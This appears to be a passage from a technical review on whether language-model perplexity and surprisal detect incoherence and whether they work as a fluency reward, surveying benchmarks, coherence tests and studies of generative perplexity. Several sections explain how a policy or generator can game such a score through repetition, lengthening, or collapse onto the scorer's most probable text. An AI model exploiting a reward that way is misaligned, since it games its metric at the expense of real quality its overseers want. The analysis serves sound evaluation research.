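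A fluency reward has no set of right answers to compare with the scorer's confidence, so this result does not transfer directly. But the logarithm causes a related problem by making a token's effect depend on how improbable it is, which is a poor guide to how serious a fault is. In Xie and colleagues' question-writing experiment, a rare name was enough to lower a question's reward. Calling Marta an only child contradicts an earlier sentence, but it uses very common words and could well add less surprisal than an unfamiliar surname. Averaging over fewer tokens would not solve this.

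### LongPPL and the evidence for it

Fang and colleagues began with a test in which a model has to find a number in a long list. As the list grew from 2,000 to 28,000 tokens, the accuracy of one model, Yi-6B, fell from 100% to 48%, and its perplexity on the tokens of the correct answer rose from about 1.5 to above 2. Its perplexity on the stock phrases around the answer, which can be predicted without distant information, stayed near 2.2. Averaging perplexity over both kinds of token hid most of the decline.

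Ordinary documents have no marked answers, so Fang and colleagues devised LongPPL, which looks for tokens that depend on distant text. A strong reference model scores every token twice, once with all the preceding text and once with roughly the last 4,096 tokens. A token counts as a key token if

log P(token | full context) − log P(token | short context) > 2

and

log P(token | full context) > −2

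The first condition means that distant text makes the token more than 7.4 times as probable. The second removes tokens that the reference model gives a probability below about 0.14 even with the full context, since these are hard to predict for other reasons. In the number-finding test, the two conditions together separated answer tokens from the rest with 98.2% accuracy. LongPPL is the tested model's perplexity on the key tokens alone.

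Fang and colleagues compared nine models on long US government reports. LongPPL had correlations of −0.96, −0.86 and −0.84 with scores on three long-context benchmarks, where a strongly negative correlation is better. Plain perplexity had correlations of −0.11, 0.31 and 0.33. CLEX-7B had the second-best plain perplexity of the nine models and the worst LongPPL.

LongPPL depends on a good choice of tokens. When each model picked its own key tokens, most of the scores fell between 1.64 and 1.75 and no longer separated strong models from weak ones. Without the second condition, LongPPL hardly correlated with the benchmark it was tested on.

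Fang and colleagues found that fewer than 10% of the tokens in the government reports met even the first condition for being a key token. If a model's loss fell by one nat on every key token and stayed the same on all other tokens, its plain perplexity would fall by less than 10%.

Later work mostly supports LongPPL as a way to compare models. Bertsch, Soldaini and colleagues (2026), in *Cracks in the Foundation*, trained 26 models of about 7 billion parameters on the same data, varying only details of their design. LongPPL tracked two long-context benchmarks closely, although the model with the third-best score on one of them, HELMET, ranked only thirteenth on LongPPL. Average training loss, which is the logarithm of plain perplexity on the training text, predicted HELMET scores poorly. It explained 29% of the variation in those scores at the end of the first stage of training, and 6% after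 the models had trained on longer texts.

*Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures* (Qiao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found that seven designs had nearly identical average loss but clearly different LongPPL early in training. The differences in LongPPL shrank as training continued. Loss was measured on web pages and LongPPL on government reports, so some of the contrast may come from the different texts. In *Don't Stop Long-Context Continual Pre-Training Too Early* (2026), Qiao's group followed one model through about 100 billion tokens of training on long texts. Its LongPPL kept falling while its scores on RULER, another long-context benchmark, generally rose.

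Other results complicate the claim that plain perplexity fails because it averages. *A Comprehensive Survey on Long Context Language Modeling* (2025) describes an experiment that extended one model, Llama 2 7B, to longer texts by several methods. Plain perplexity correlated with long-context performance across the resulting versions. These versions all divided text into the same tokens, but the nine models of Fang and colleagues did not. A model with longer tokens tends to have a higher surprisal per token for the same text, which may explain some of the mismatch Fang and colleagues found. Token length cannot explain all of it, because the models of Bertsch and colleagues also shared one set of tokens.

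Whether only a few tokens benefit from distant text also depends on how large a gain counts as a benefit. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *What Kinds of Tokens Benefit from Distant Text?*, doubled the context available to three models on novels and other books. Between 40% and 55% of tokens became more probable, and 35% to 46% became less so. The gains were larger where the added text contained the same word sequences, and part of the improvement seemed to come from the models becoming more confident in general, whether or not their predictions were right. This suggests that small gains are common and often have little to do with understanding. But repetition does not explain LongPPL's success. When Fang and colleagues computed perplexity only on repeated word sequences, its correlations with the benchmarks were much weaker, between −0.05 and −0.41.

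Plain perplexity can be a useful guide on short texts. Prasad and colleagues compared 14 kinds of worked solution and found that lower perplexity under the 4B model correlated with higher accuracy after training (rank correlation 0.82), even though perplexity responded only weakly to irrelevant steps.

All of this evidence concerns reference texts or worked solutions, and LongPPL would work badly as a reward for generated text. It keeps the tokens that distant text makes more probable, while a contradiction consists of words that distant text should make less probable. The sale of Marta's bicycle lowers the probability that she rides it, so the words describing the ride would fail the first condition and drop out of the average. The full context makes every word of a paragraph copied from several pages earlier easy to predict, so those words would meet both conditions and raise the reward.

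## Tests of whether word probabilities detect incoherence

Researchers test whether a scorer detects incoherence by damaging one thing in a copy of a coherent text and comparing the average surprisal of the two versions. The scorer has detected the damage if the damaged copy has the higher surprisal. Its accuracy is the share of text pairs in which this happens, so random guessing would give 50%.

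The method comes from tests of grammar. The verb in "The woman play the guitar" should have a higher surprisal than the verb in "The woman plays the guitar". The sentences are otherwise identical, so the verb form must cause the difference. In longer texts, researchers can score the whole text or only the part where the alteration should affect surprisal.

A test that compares coherent and incoherent versions of the same text is easier than the task a fluency reward faces, because the two versions are otherwise nearly identical and even a tiny difference in the right direction counts as a detection. A failure on such a test is therefore stronger evidence against the reward than a success is in its favor.

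### CoherenceGym

Beyer and colleagues built a collection of these pairs, called CoherenceGym, and tested two small models on it, the smallest GPT-2 (117 million parameters) and DialoGPT (345 million parameters), a version of GPT-2 trained further on Reddit conversations. The table gives the share of pairs in which the damaged version had the higher surprisal.

| Damage | Part scored | Pairs | GPT-2 | DialoGPT |
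|---|---|---|---|---|
| All sentences of a story shuffled | Whole story | 1,871 | 86% | 78% |
| All but the last sentence shuffled | Last sentence | 1,871 | 50% | 44% |
| All turns of a dialogue shuffled | Whole dialogue | 967 | 96% | 86% |
| All but the last turn shuffled | Last turn | 967 | 72% | 55% |
| Implausible ending to a story | Ending | 1,871 | 61% | 57% |
| Wrong noun in place of a pronoun | Whole sentence | 273 | 53% | 55% |
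| Wrong noun in place of a pronoun | Words after the noun | 273 | 59% | 57% |
| Speaker contradicts an earlier statement | Second statement | 4,041 | – | 59% |

The stories have five sentences each. In one, the narrator joins friends who love dancing at a club, dances terribly and breaks a friend's toe, and is asked to stay home the next weekend. When Beyer and colleagues shuffled all five sentences, GPT-2 gave the shuffled version a higher surprisal in 86% of the stories. When they shuffled only the first four and scored the fifth, the result was no better than chance, so the order of the earlier sentences made no consistent difference to how well GPT-2 predicted the last one. The higher surprisal in the fully shuffled stories therefore probably comes from sentences that no longer fit their immediate neighbours.

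The result for implausible endings was only modestly above chance. In the false ending to the dancing story, the friends kept inviting the narrator because the narrator was so much fun. This ending uses ordinary words about friends and invitations, so only the events of the story make it unlikely.

In one sentence from the pronoun test, city councilmen refuse demonstrators a permit because "they" fear violence. Beyer and colleagues replaced "they" with either "the city councilmen" or "the demonstrators". Averaging weakened the signal even within one sentence. GPT-2 gave the version with the right noun a higher probability in 59% of the pairs when the researchers scored only the words after the noun, but in 53% when they averaged over the whole sentence.

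The contradiction test uses pairs of texts with the same words. In one version, a speaker contradicts themselves, for example by claiming to be a nurse and then a kindergarten teacher. The other version marks a change of speaker between the two claims, so the test only works for dialogue models. DialoGPT assigned higher surprisal to the self-contradiction in 59% of pairs. Some pairs were not real contradictions, which may have lowered the score. In one, the speaker loves art and wants to be a famous artist but is a kindergarten teacher.

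GPT-2 did much better on some connectives, the words that state how two clauses are related. Beyer and colleagues swapped connectives in speeches from the European Parliament and scored the words that followed. When "since" referred to time, replacing it raised the surprisal in 94% to 98% of the pairs, depending on the replacement. Many of these swaps probably also damage the grammar, as in "although 1999". When "since" gave a reason, replacing it with "although" raised the surprisal in only 61% of the pairs. This swap usually leaves the grammar intact but reverses the logic.

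A further test replaced pronouns with the phrases they referred to, which makes a text clumsy more than incoherent. In one example, a speaker mentions a man at the top of a ladder and adds that "you can't see him yet", and the altered version replaces "him" with "the man at the top of the ladder". In fiction, GPT-2 gave the repetitive version a higher average surprisal in only 42% of 98 pairs. Repetition can lower the average even where a pronoun would read better.

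### Why shuffling is a flawed test

Shuffling is the most common way to make incoherent text because it needs no human labelling, but it does not always produce incoherence. Beyer and colleagues read some of the pairs in which GPT-2 had failed to detect a shuffled context, and found that the last sentence sometimes still followed naturally from the sentence now before it. Some of the apparent failures in the table are therefore caused by the test rather than the model. Shuffling also doesn't show which feature of a text a model has responded to, since it disrupts pronoun references, time order and causal links at once.

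A high score can also be misleading. In *Can Transformer Models Measure Coherence In Text?*, Laban, Dai and colleagues (2021) trained RoBERTa, a language model that reads text in both directions, to tell original *Wall Street Journal* articles from shuffled ones. After ten minutes of training, the model reached 97.8% accuracy, the highest reported at the time. They argue that it had probably learned to recognise shuffled text without learning much about coherence. Earlier work had already found that models with better shuffle scores were not necessarily better at ranking machine-written summaries.

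One proposal is to test only models that have never trained on shuffled text. In this test, GPT-2 Medium gave the original article a higher probability than the shuffled version in 91.2% of cases. The figure was 47.2% for the smallest GPT-2 and 73.2% for GPT-2 Large, so a larger model was not always better. On legislation, all three scored at least 92%.

The group then made the test harder by shuffling blocks of sentences while keeping the order within each block. Shuffling a 20-sentence article one sentence at a time disturbs nearly all of the 19 joins between sentences. Shuffling it in blocks of five can disturb at most three, although the article is still out of order. As the blocks grew from one sentence to five, GPT-2 Medium's average accuracy over news, legislation and Reddit stories fell from 94.5% to 77.9%. On Reddit stories alone, it fell from 89.5% to 53.8%, close to chance.

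With blocks of five sentences, human readers were right on 94% of news articles, the only texts they judged, while GPT-2 Medium was right on 85.3%. The readers took about 40% longer with blocks of three to five sentences than with smaller ones, so larger blocks made the task harder for them too. GPT-2's decline with larger blocks fits the argument that surprisal depends mainly on the number of abrupt changes in a text.

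### How far back the order of words matters

Several studies have measured how much a model's predictions depend on distant text. In *Sharp Nearby, Fuzzy Far Away*, Khandelwal, He and colleagues (2018) tested an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads one word at a time and carries a running summary forward. They trained it on normal text, then altered the earlier words during testing. The model used about 200 tokens of earlier text. Shuffling the words within a 20-token stretch affected predictions a great deal if the stretch was the most recent one, but far less if it was further back. Shuffling everything more than 50 tokens back had no effect. Replacing those distant words with random text did make predictions worse, so the model still used the words themselves, roughly as a guide to the topic.

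O'Connor and Andreas (2021), in *What Context Features Can Transformer Language Models Use?*, found that distant order did carry useful information. They used Transformers with the design of GPT-2 and trained a separate model for each kind of damage, so that each was used to the damaged text it would see in testing. They then calculated how much of the benefit of 512 extra tokens of context the damage had removed:

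share removed = (loss with damaged context − loss with intact context) / (loss without the context − loss with intact context)

Loss here is the average surprisal per token. If the extra context lowers the loss from 3.10 to 3.05, for example, and a shuffled version lowers it only to 3.06, shuffling has removed 20% of the benefit. The results depended on how far the predicted words were from the end of the damaged part:

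| Damage to the 512 tokens | Within 256 tokens | 256 to 512 tokens away |
|---|---|---|
| All words shuffled | 41% | 84% |
| Words shuffled within groups of three | 14% | 41% |
| Whole sentences shuffled | 17% | 14% |
| Replaced with earlier text from the same article | 55% | 69% |

The order of distant words was therefore useful, but the order of whole sentences mattered little. Shuffling words within groups of three can turn "man bites dog" into "dog bites man", yet it removed only 14% of the benefit at the shorter distance, so most of what the models gained from the context did not depend on who had done what to whom.

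The two studies seem to disagree about word order for several reasons. An LSTM has to compress everything it has read into a running summary, whereas a Transformer can refer back to each earlier token, so it can make better use of the order of distant words. The studies also used different tests. Khandelwal and colleagues tested how an already trained model responded to text unlike any in its training data. O'Connor and Andreas point out that such a model may do badly because the input is unfamiliar, even if the altered text has lost no useful information. But this would exaggerate the importance of word order in the 2018 study, so it cannot explain why the effect there was so small.

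The way the results are expressed probably explains more. In *Multi-scale Transformer Language Models*, Subramanian, Collobert and colleagues (2020) ran a test like the 2018 one on Transformers. They shuffled the first 256 of 512 tokens and found almost no change in the predictions more than 50 tokens later. So a Transformer can also look insensitive to distant order when the effect is measured as a change in surprisal. O'Connor and Andreas instead report effects as a share of the benefit from extra context, which is small. Extending the context from 256 to 768 tokens lowered perplexity by only about 4%, or 0.04 nats per token, so losing even 84% of that benefit would raise surprisal by only about 0.03 nats per token.

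For a fluency reward, the absolute change is what counts, and it comes from a fixed scorer that has trained on normal text, as in the 2018 design. Most of that scorer's predictive power comes from nearby words. When Subramanian and colleagues cut the context that each layer of their model could use from 512 tokens to 8, perplexity on books rose only from 16.95 to 20.19. (Information can pass from layer to layer, so some of it could still travel further than 8 tokens.)

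These were small models. Barenholtz (2026), in *A scaling law of contextual persistence in human language*, used two larger ones, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. He chose a 30-token passage in the middle of each document and measured its perplexity as he gave the model more and more of the preceding text, up to 1,024 tokens. He repeated this with the preceding words shuffled. The difference between the two results shows how much word order helps the model predict the passage, apart from the words themselves.

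The arrangement of earlier words still helped prediction at distances close to 1,000 tokens in all ten collections of writing and speech. Its effect per token was roughly proportional to 1/d, where d is the distance, so a token 500 places back contributed about a tenth as much as one 50 places back. But when Barenholtz shuffled whole sentences and left each one intact, the effect of their order was concentrated at short range and approached zero beyond about 100 tokens. The long-range benefit came from the sentences' content and hardly at all from their order. A scorer of this kind could therefore respond to a fact stated several paragraphs earlier, but the order of those paragraphs would barely affect the current paragraph's score.

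### How an earlier mention can hide incoherence

Earlier text can also make incoherence harder for a scorer to detect. In *When Context Misleads*, Takmaz, Kumar and colleagues (2026) studied coherence illusions, in which a passage seems to make sense because a word in it matches something mentioned before. They tested ten language models, six trained mainly for Dutch and four for many languages, on short Dutch stories that psychologists had written for experiments with human readers.

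In one story, Megan finds a bowl of fruit in a hotel lobby. The next morning she "again" eats an apple, which makes sense only if she ate an apple the first time. Each story has four versions, which here differ in what Megan ate and what she did not eat. The table gives the total surprisal, in bits, of the words after "again" that describe eating an apple, averaged over 36 such stories. GEITje is a Dutch model with 7 billion parameters, and the GPT-Neo used here is a Dutch model with 125 million.

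| What the story says first | Coherent? | GEITje | GPT-Neo |
|---|---|---|---|
| She ate a yellow apple but not a green apple | Yes | 5.1 | 7.8 |
| She ate a yellow apple but not a green pear | Yes | 6.2 | 9.4 |
| She ate a yellow pear but not a green apple | No | 10.7 | 10.4 |
| She ate a yellow pear but not a green pear | No | 19.4 | 16.4 |

All ten models put the four versions in this order. Surprisal was higher in the incoherent stories, so the probabilities did reflect the incoherence. But mentioning the apple that Megan did not eat lowered GEITje's surprisal from 19.4 to 10.7 bits, even though it did not make "again" correct.

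The last row also overstates how well surprisal detects incoherence. In that version the story has never mentioned an apple, so the word would be fairly surprising even without "again". The two middle rows make a fairer comparison because each version mentions one apple and one pear. In this comparison, incoherence raised surprisal by 4.5 bits with GEITje but only 1.0 bit with GPT-Neo. In a second set of stories, a manager eats a pear, an assistant eats an apple, and the manager then "again" eats an apple. GPT-Neo's surprisal was almost the same for the incoherent version (11.5 bits) as for the coherent one with a single apple (11.4 bits). GEITje's surprisal was 10.4 bits for the incoherent version and 6.7 bits for the coherent one. GEITje, the larger model, was better at tracking who had eaten what, though the two models also differ in their training.

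Human readers are susceptible to the same illusion. In the original eye-tracking experiments, they read the incoherent ending more easily if the story had mentioned a matching item, and surprisal helped predict how long they looked at the words. Surprisal may therefore model a reader's first reaction well but still be a poor guide to whether the story makes sense.

The effect matters for contradictions because a contradiction usually mentions the same thing twice. If Marta sells her bicycle, a later ride on it becomes implausible, but the earlier mention makes the word "bicycle" easier to predict, even for a model that doesn't understand what selling means.

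### Contradictions in stories and the effect of scale

de Langis, Öncel and colleagues (2025), in *Mary, the Cheeseburger-Eating Vegetarian*, tested larger models on contradictions of this kind. They used 25 pairs of stories, 18 of them from a study of human reading. In each pair, the two versions share an introduction, a target sentence and a conclusion, and differ only in a passage before the target sentence. Mary orders a cheeseburger in both versions of her story, for example, but only one of them has established that she is a vegetarian.

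Every model gave the target sentence a higher average perplexity when it contradicted the story. With Llama-3.1-70B, sentences that contradicted a character's traits had an average perplexity of 11.7, against 6.3 for the same sentences in a coherent story. As a way to tell the two versions apart, the perplexity of the target sentence had the following accuracy:

| Model family | Smaller model | Larger model |
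|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8 and 70 billion parameters) | 88% | 88% |
| Qwen2.5 (7 and 72 billion parameters) | 69% | 83% |

These results are much better than DialoGPT's 59% on contradictions, although the tests are too different for a direct comparison. Larger Qwen models clearly did better than smaller ones, but size made no difference among the Llama models. With 25 pairs, a single story can change the result by several points, and de Langis and colleagues ran the larger models at lower numerical precision, which may have reduced their accuracy somewhat. Together with the Dutch results, these results suggest that larger scorers detect incoherence better but still miss some of it. The largest scorer in these tests, Qwen2.5-72B, dates from 2024, and the much stronger models of 2026 may detect more.

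De Langis and colleagues also report that models responded more strongly to events that violated a setting, such as wearing old jeans to a formal restaurant, than to behaviour that violated a character's traits. They suggest that the models relied more on general world knowledge than on the story. The perplexity figures give this only limited support. Sentences about settings had higher perplexity even in coherent stories, so the same proportional increase produces a larger difference. With Llama-3.1-70B, average perplexity rose by 96% for settings and 86% for traits, and with Qwen2.5-72B the increase was larger for traits. In a separate test, simple classifiers trained on the models' internal activations also tended to detect setting violations more easily.

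Those classifiers were less accurate at the end of the story than at the end of the target sentence. With activations from Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy in telling whether a story was coherent fell from 85% to 67%. With the 70-billion-parameter model, it fell from 94% to 82%. The model may still have been able to refer back to the information at the earlier position, but that information was harder to detect in the state from which the model predicted what came next.

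The experiment was easier than scoring an unfamiliar text for two reasons. First, the researchers knew which sentence to examine. If that sentence had 15 of a story's 300 tokens, the rise from 6.3 to 11.7 would increase the whole story's perplexity by only about 3%. Second, none of the stories had surprising but coherent events. De Langis and colleagues note that their measures may have picked up unexpectedness rather than incoherence. A good plot twist is also unexpected, so a fluency reward would penalise it in the same way as a mistake.

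### Detecting incoherence without a matching pair

A reward has to score a new text without a coherent version to compare it with. Golovneva and colleagues also didn't compare versions of the same text, but compared intact chains of reasoning with damaged versions of other chains. This may be one reason why they found much weaker effects of shuffling than CoherenceGym did.

*Coherence-Aware Distributional Evaluation of Open-Ended Text Generation* comes closer to this situation by comparing whole collections of text. It tests measures on 500 human-written passages of 100 to 400 words, damaged in nine ways. As a control, a language model paraphrased the passages without changing their meaning, because any rewriting can change perplexity a little. A useful measure of coherence should respond more to the damage than to the paraphrasing.

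The table shows how far each change moved the collection's GPT-2 perplexity from that of a separate collection of human writing. Each value is the difference in perplexity minus the average difference that arises by chance between two samples of human text, divided by the standard deviation of those chance differences.

| Change to the passages | Shift |
|---|---|
| Broken transitions between sentences | 0.5 |
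| Cause and effect reversed | 0.8 |
| Contradictions added | 1.1 |
| Harmless paraphrase | 1.4 |
| Topic drift | 1.8 |
| Sentences shuffled | 7.4 |
| Sentences from other documents mixed in | 35.9 |
| Words shuffled | 46.9 |
| Sentences repeated | 62.4 |
| Sentences from a diffusion language model mixed in | 62.4 |

Perplexity changed a lot when words were scrambled or sentences came from elsewhere, and moderately when sentences were shuffled. Contradictions, reversed causes and broken transitions changed it less than the harmless paraphrase did. These results are for the most severe version of each kind of damage in the study, so the weak response is not due to the errors being too subtle. However, the study used GPT-2 to compute perplexity, and the results for Llama and Qwen suggest that a larger model would respond more to contradictions.

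The table measures distance from human writing in either direction. Scrambling words raises perplexity, but the large shift for repeated sentences was probably a decrease, as in the experiments of Golovneva and colleagues.

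## Which texts get the lowest perplexity

The tests above use deliberately damaged human writing. The texts with the lowest perplexity matter more for a fluency reward, because training pushes a model toward them. Researchers saw what those texts look like when they had language models write by choosing the most probable words.

### Searching for probable text

Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, had GPT-2 Large continue the openings of web pages for up to 200 tokens and compared several ways of choosing the tokens. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable next token. Beam search extends several partial texts at once, here 16, in search of a continuation with a high overall probability. Plain sampling draws each token at random according to the model's probabilities. Nucleus sampling, which the paper proposed, also draws at random,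 but only from the most probable tokens, here those that together hold 95% of the probability. GPT-2 Large then scored the continuations.

| Source of the text | Perplexity | Texts ending in a loop |
|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 1.48 | 28.94% |
| Greedy decoding | 1.50 | 73.66% |
| Human writers | 12.38 | 0.28% |
| Nucleus sampling | 13.13 | 0.36% |
| Plain sampling | 22.73 | 0.22% |

A text counts as ending in a loop if its last phrase occurs at least three times in a row. One beam search sample keeps repeating a promise "to provide an overview of the current state-of-the-art" in computer vision. Plain sampling instead picks too many unlikely words, and the text soon stops making sense. Holtzman and colleagues therefore argue that generated text should have a perplexity close to that of human text, and that a lower perplexity usually means less variety and more loops.

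Repetition loops sustain themselves because each time a phrase occurs, GPT-2 gives the next occurrence a higher probability. This held for the vast majority of phrases tested, including randomly sampled ones. Human writing is much less probable per token than the text beam search found, so a better search would not have found good text with an even lower perplexity. Holtzman and colleagues suggest that this is a property of language itself, because people avoid stating the obvious, and so good writers keep choosing words that a reader could not have predicted.

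*Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training* (2019) found the same tendency in another Transformer. With greedy decoding, 43% of the word sequences in its continuations were repeats, compared with 0.5% in human text. Researchers still disagree about the cause. Some attribute the repetition to the self-reinforcing loops, while *Repetition In Repetition Out* (2023) shows that the share of repeated words in the training data has a large influence. Either way, the scorer gives repeated text a high probability, so the cause makes little difference for a fluency reward.

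### Repetition, length, punctuation and plain words

In *Perplexity by PLM Is Unreliable for Evaluating Text Quality*, Wang, Deng and colleagues (2022) measured how much repetition it takes to lower a text's perplexity. They took 2,786 passages from good Wikipedia articles, repeated the last few tokens of each, and scored the results with GPT-2 Large.

| Repeated ending | Extra copies | Average perplexity | Passages whose perplexity rose |
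|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 412.0 | – |
| Last token | 1 | 235.4 | 70.2% |
| Last token | 3 | 87.8 | 24.6% |
| Last token | 9 | 36.5 | 0.5% |
| Last 10 tokens | 1 | 35.7 | 2.4% |
| Last 10 tokens | 3 | 14.4 | 0% |

A few passages with enormous perplexities dominate the averages, so the last column is more informative. Repeating one token once usually raised perplexity, so a perplexity-based scorer would correctly penalise it. But repeating the token nine times, or adding one extra copy of the last ten tokens, lowered perplexity in almost every passage, so the scorer would give these more serious errors a better score.

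Length and punctuation also affect perplexity. Most passages shorter than 25 tokens had perplexities between 100 and 1,000, although they were as good as the longer ones, and perplexity became fairly stable only above 100 tokens. In one example, a sentence about the emperor Nero's popular rulings had a perplexity of 77.3 and a sentence about his critics had 187.9, but the two joined together had 60.6. Removing the final punctuation mark from each passage raised the average from 169 to 280. A policy could therefore increase its reward by ending each sentence with a full stop, which would improve the text, or simply by writing longer sentences.

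Plain vocabulary also lowers perplexity. *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* studied ways to make models write about a chosen subject, such as carrots. A simple, well-formed passage about carrots and vitamin A had a perplexity of 5.15, while the opening of a fairy tale about a rabbit "in a land of eternal twilight" had 17.47. A string of "carrots are carrot" had the lowest perplexity of the three, at 4.29.

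Across 48 combinations of model and method, perplexity had a rank correlation of 0 with judged fluency. The type-token ratio (the number of different words divided by the total number of words) had a correlation of 0.81, largely because many of the bad texts repeated the chosen word. A random list of different words would have a perfect ratio, so the ratio alone would be no better a reward than perplexity.

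### Generative perplexity and its collapsed optimum

Researchers who build diffusion language models often evaluate them with generative perplexity, the perplexity of a model's own samples under a separate, fixed scorer, usually GPT-2 Large. They do so because ordinary perplexity is hard to compute for these models. A left-to-right model gives the probability of a human text directly, through the chain rule, but a diffusion model can reach the same text by a huge number of refinement paths, and summing over all of them to get the exact probability would take too long. Formulas can bound the probability, but how close the bound is to the true value varies between types of model. Generating samples from each model and scoring them is much easier.

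Franca and Tong (2026), in *Hacking Generative Perplexity*, analyse what this number measures. Let G(x) be the probability that the generator writes text x, and R(x) the probability that the scorer gives it. If all texts have L tokens, then

log generative perplexity = −(1/L) Σ G(x) log R(x) = (1/L) × [H(G) + KL(G‖R)]

The sum runs over all possible texts. H(G) is the generator's entropy, −Σ G(x) log G(x), which measures how varied its texts are. KL(G‖R) is the KL divergence of the generator from the scorer, Σ G(x) log (G(x)/R(x)). Adding the two cancels the log G(x) terms and leaves the middle expression.

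Ordinary perplexity has the same two parts, entropy and divergence, but its entropy is that of the human test text. That entropy is the same for every model being compared, so a lower perplexity always means a smaller divergence. In generative perplexity, the entropy is that of the generator, so a generator can lower its score by writing less varied texts.

Suppose there are only four possible texts, each one token long, and the scorer gives them probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. A generator that matches these probabilities exactly has a divergence of 0 and an entropy of 1.28 nats, so its generative perplexity is 3.60. A generator that always writes the most probable text has a divergence of 0.92 nats and an entropy of 0, so its generative perplexity is 2.50. The score improves steadily as a generator collapses from the first behaviour to the second, and it is 3.00 when the generator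 behaves like each half the time.

The logarithm of generative perplexity is the average of −log R(x) over the generator's texts, divided by L. This average can't be lower than the smallest value of −log R(x), which is the value for x*, the scorer's most probable text. A generator therefore gets the lowest possible perplexity by writing x* every time, or by choosing among texts that tie for most probable. Even if R matched human writing perfectly, a generator that also matched it would have higher perplexity than one that wrote only x*.

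A fluency reward based on log-perplexity has the same optimum for texts of a fixed length, because its average over the policy's samples is the same quantity with the sign reversed.

### Four generators that need no training

The proof describes an extreme case that a real generator might never reach, so Franca and Tong tested whether crude methods could score well without finding x*. They wrote four small programs that use only counts of tokens and phrases in a collection of text. The programs are not trained and do not use the scorer.

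- **Top-k IID** draws every token independently from the k most common tokens, in proportion to their frequency.
- **Mirror-k** fills the first half of the text in the same way and then copies it to make the second half.
- **Periodic-k** lists the k most common tokens in order of frequency and repeats the list until the text is long enough.
- **Phrase bank-m** picks phrases at random from the m most common five-token phrases and strings them together.

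The table compares them with human text and some of the 12 trained models on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. Each text has up to 1,024 tokens. Word entropy is a common check for repetition, and the next part explains it. The last column shows ratings by Nemotron, a large judge model, with higher ratings being better.

| Source | Generative perplexity | Word entropy | Judge rating |
|---|---|---|---|
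| Human text | 17.1 | 5.48 | 2553 |
| CoBit-M | 19.3 | 5.39 | 1691 |
| **Periodic-400** | 19.6 | 5.93 | 679 |
| Plaid | 20.7 | 5.32 | 2026 |
| ELF-M | 22.0 | 5.20 | 1817 |
| Left-to-right model | 35.3 | 5.58 | 1681 |
| **Mirror-5000** | 40.8 | 5.20 | 727 |
| **Phrase bank-5000** | 60.7 | 4.63 | 1294 |
| FLM | 62.8 | 5.34 | 1495 |
| RePlaid | 70.6 | 5.52 | 1513 |
| Duo | 90.8 | 5.43 | 1447 |
| **Top-64 IID** | 99.9 | 3.78 | 709 |
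| MDLM | 110.5 | 5.64 | 1505 |

Periodic-400 produces the same text every time, starting with a comma, "the", a full stop, "to", "of" and "and". Only one trained model, CoBit-M, had a lower perplexity. Plaid, which has 1.3 billion parameters and produces mostly grammatical English, had a slightly higher perplexity than Periodic-400.

The list gets a low perplexity because it repeats. In a text of 1,024 tokens, the first 400 are new and the other 624 are copies. If the copies add almost nothing to the total loss, the new tokens must average about 7.6 nats each, a perplexity of about 2,000, to give the reported score. The scorer assigns the list an extremely low probability on the first pass, but averaging over the whole text hides this. Shorter lists repeat more often and get even lower perplexities. Some had a word entropy within the range of the trained models and a perplexity between 4.73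 and 7.14, far below that of human text.

Mirror-5000 works the same way. Its second half is easy to predict, which roughly halves the average surprisal and so reduces the perplexity from about 1,665 to its square root, 40.8.

The phrase bank is closer to the problem of incoherence, because every piece comes from real writing but the whole is nonsense, as in "fair treatment by DNC in the 21-year- New York City". Its perplexity of 60.7 was still lower than that of five of the 12 trained models. That perplexity is an average of 4.1 nats per token, or about 20.5 nats per five-token phrase. If the first token of each phrase contributed 10 nats, for example, the other four would average 2.6, slightly less than the 2.8 nats per token of human text.

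The joins between phrases did affect perplexity, since the phrase bank scored much worse than human text. But the phrase bank has a join every five tokens, and a text made of unrelated whole sentences would have far fewer. Common web phrases, such as requests for an email address, also recur within a sample, so repetition probably accounts for some of the phrase bank's score.

Franca and Tong repeated the comparison on LM1B, a collection of news sentences, with texts of 128 tokens. A repeated list of 64 tokens had a perplexity of 29.4, against 56.9 for the human text and 72.1 for the best trained model. A bank of 1,000 phrases scored 79.4, lower than every trained model except the best. LM1B is a strange standard for whole texts, because its creators shuffled the sentences, so even the human passages are not coherent from one sentence to the next (Pynadath, Shi and Zhang, 2026, *Generative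 Frontiers*).

### Why word entropy does not catch them

Researchers already knew that repetitive text could get a low generative perplexity, so they usually report word entropy as well. This is the entropy of the token frequencies within one sample, averaged over samples. A text that uses 400 different tokens equally often has a word entropy of log 400, or 5.99 nats, while one that repeats a single token throughout has a word entropy of 0.

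The check would raise doubts about two of the four programs, the phrase bank and Top-64 IID. Their word entropy falls below the range of 5.2 to 5.7 that Pynadath and colleagues found for most human passages in OpenWebText. Mirror-5000 just reaches that range, and Periodic-400 is above it, with the highest value of any source tested.

Word entropy fails here because it ignores token order and the differences between samples. Shuffling all the words of an essay would not change its word entropy. A generator that always writes the same text has a true entropy H(G) of 0, but its word entropy can be high if that text has a large vocabulary.

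Subtracting the true entropy from the score would remove the advantage of collapse, but nobody can estimate that entropy from a practical number of samples. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000 to the power of 1,024 possible texts of 1,024 tokens. In a set of 1,024 samples, practically every text from a trained model is different, whether the model could write a few thousand texts or many billions.

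Franca and Tong tried position-wise entropy as a substitute. It measures how much the token at each position varies from sample to sample, averaged over positions. Periodic-400 has a value of 0 because the token at any given position is the same in every sample. Dividing generative perplexity by the exponential of this entropy removes Periodic-400's advantage, but Mirror then scores better than every trained diffusion model. Mirror's tokens vary a great deal from sample to sample at each position, and the correction counts the copied half as new variety.

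### What other metrics and judges found

Franca and Tong also used six metrics that compare a collection of generated texts with a collection of human ones. On OpenWebText, all four programs had a worse average rank than any trained model. One of the metrics, MAUVE, compares the collections through GPT-2's internal representations and gives 1 for a close match. The programs scored 0.010 or less, and the trained models scored between 0.307 and 0.925.

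The trained models also ranked differently on these metrics than on perplexity. RePlaid had a higher generative perplexity than the phrase bank but the second-best average rank of all the generators. Among the trained models, CoBit-M had the lowest generative perplexity but the worst average rank. Its samples were very similar to one another, and one contains the same block of political headlines twice in a paragraph. When CoBit-M and a smaller relative of ELF-M took more refinement steps, their perplexity fell but their distance from human text grew. So collapse also happens in trained models that nobody designed to exploit the score.

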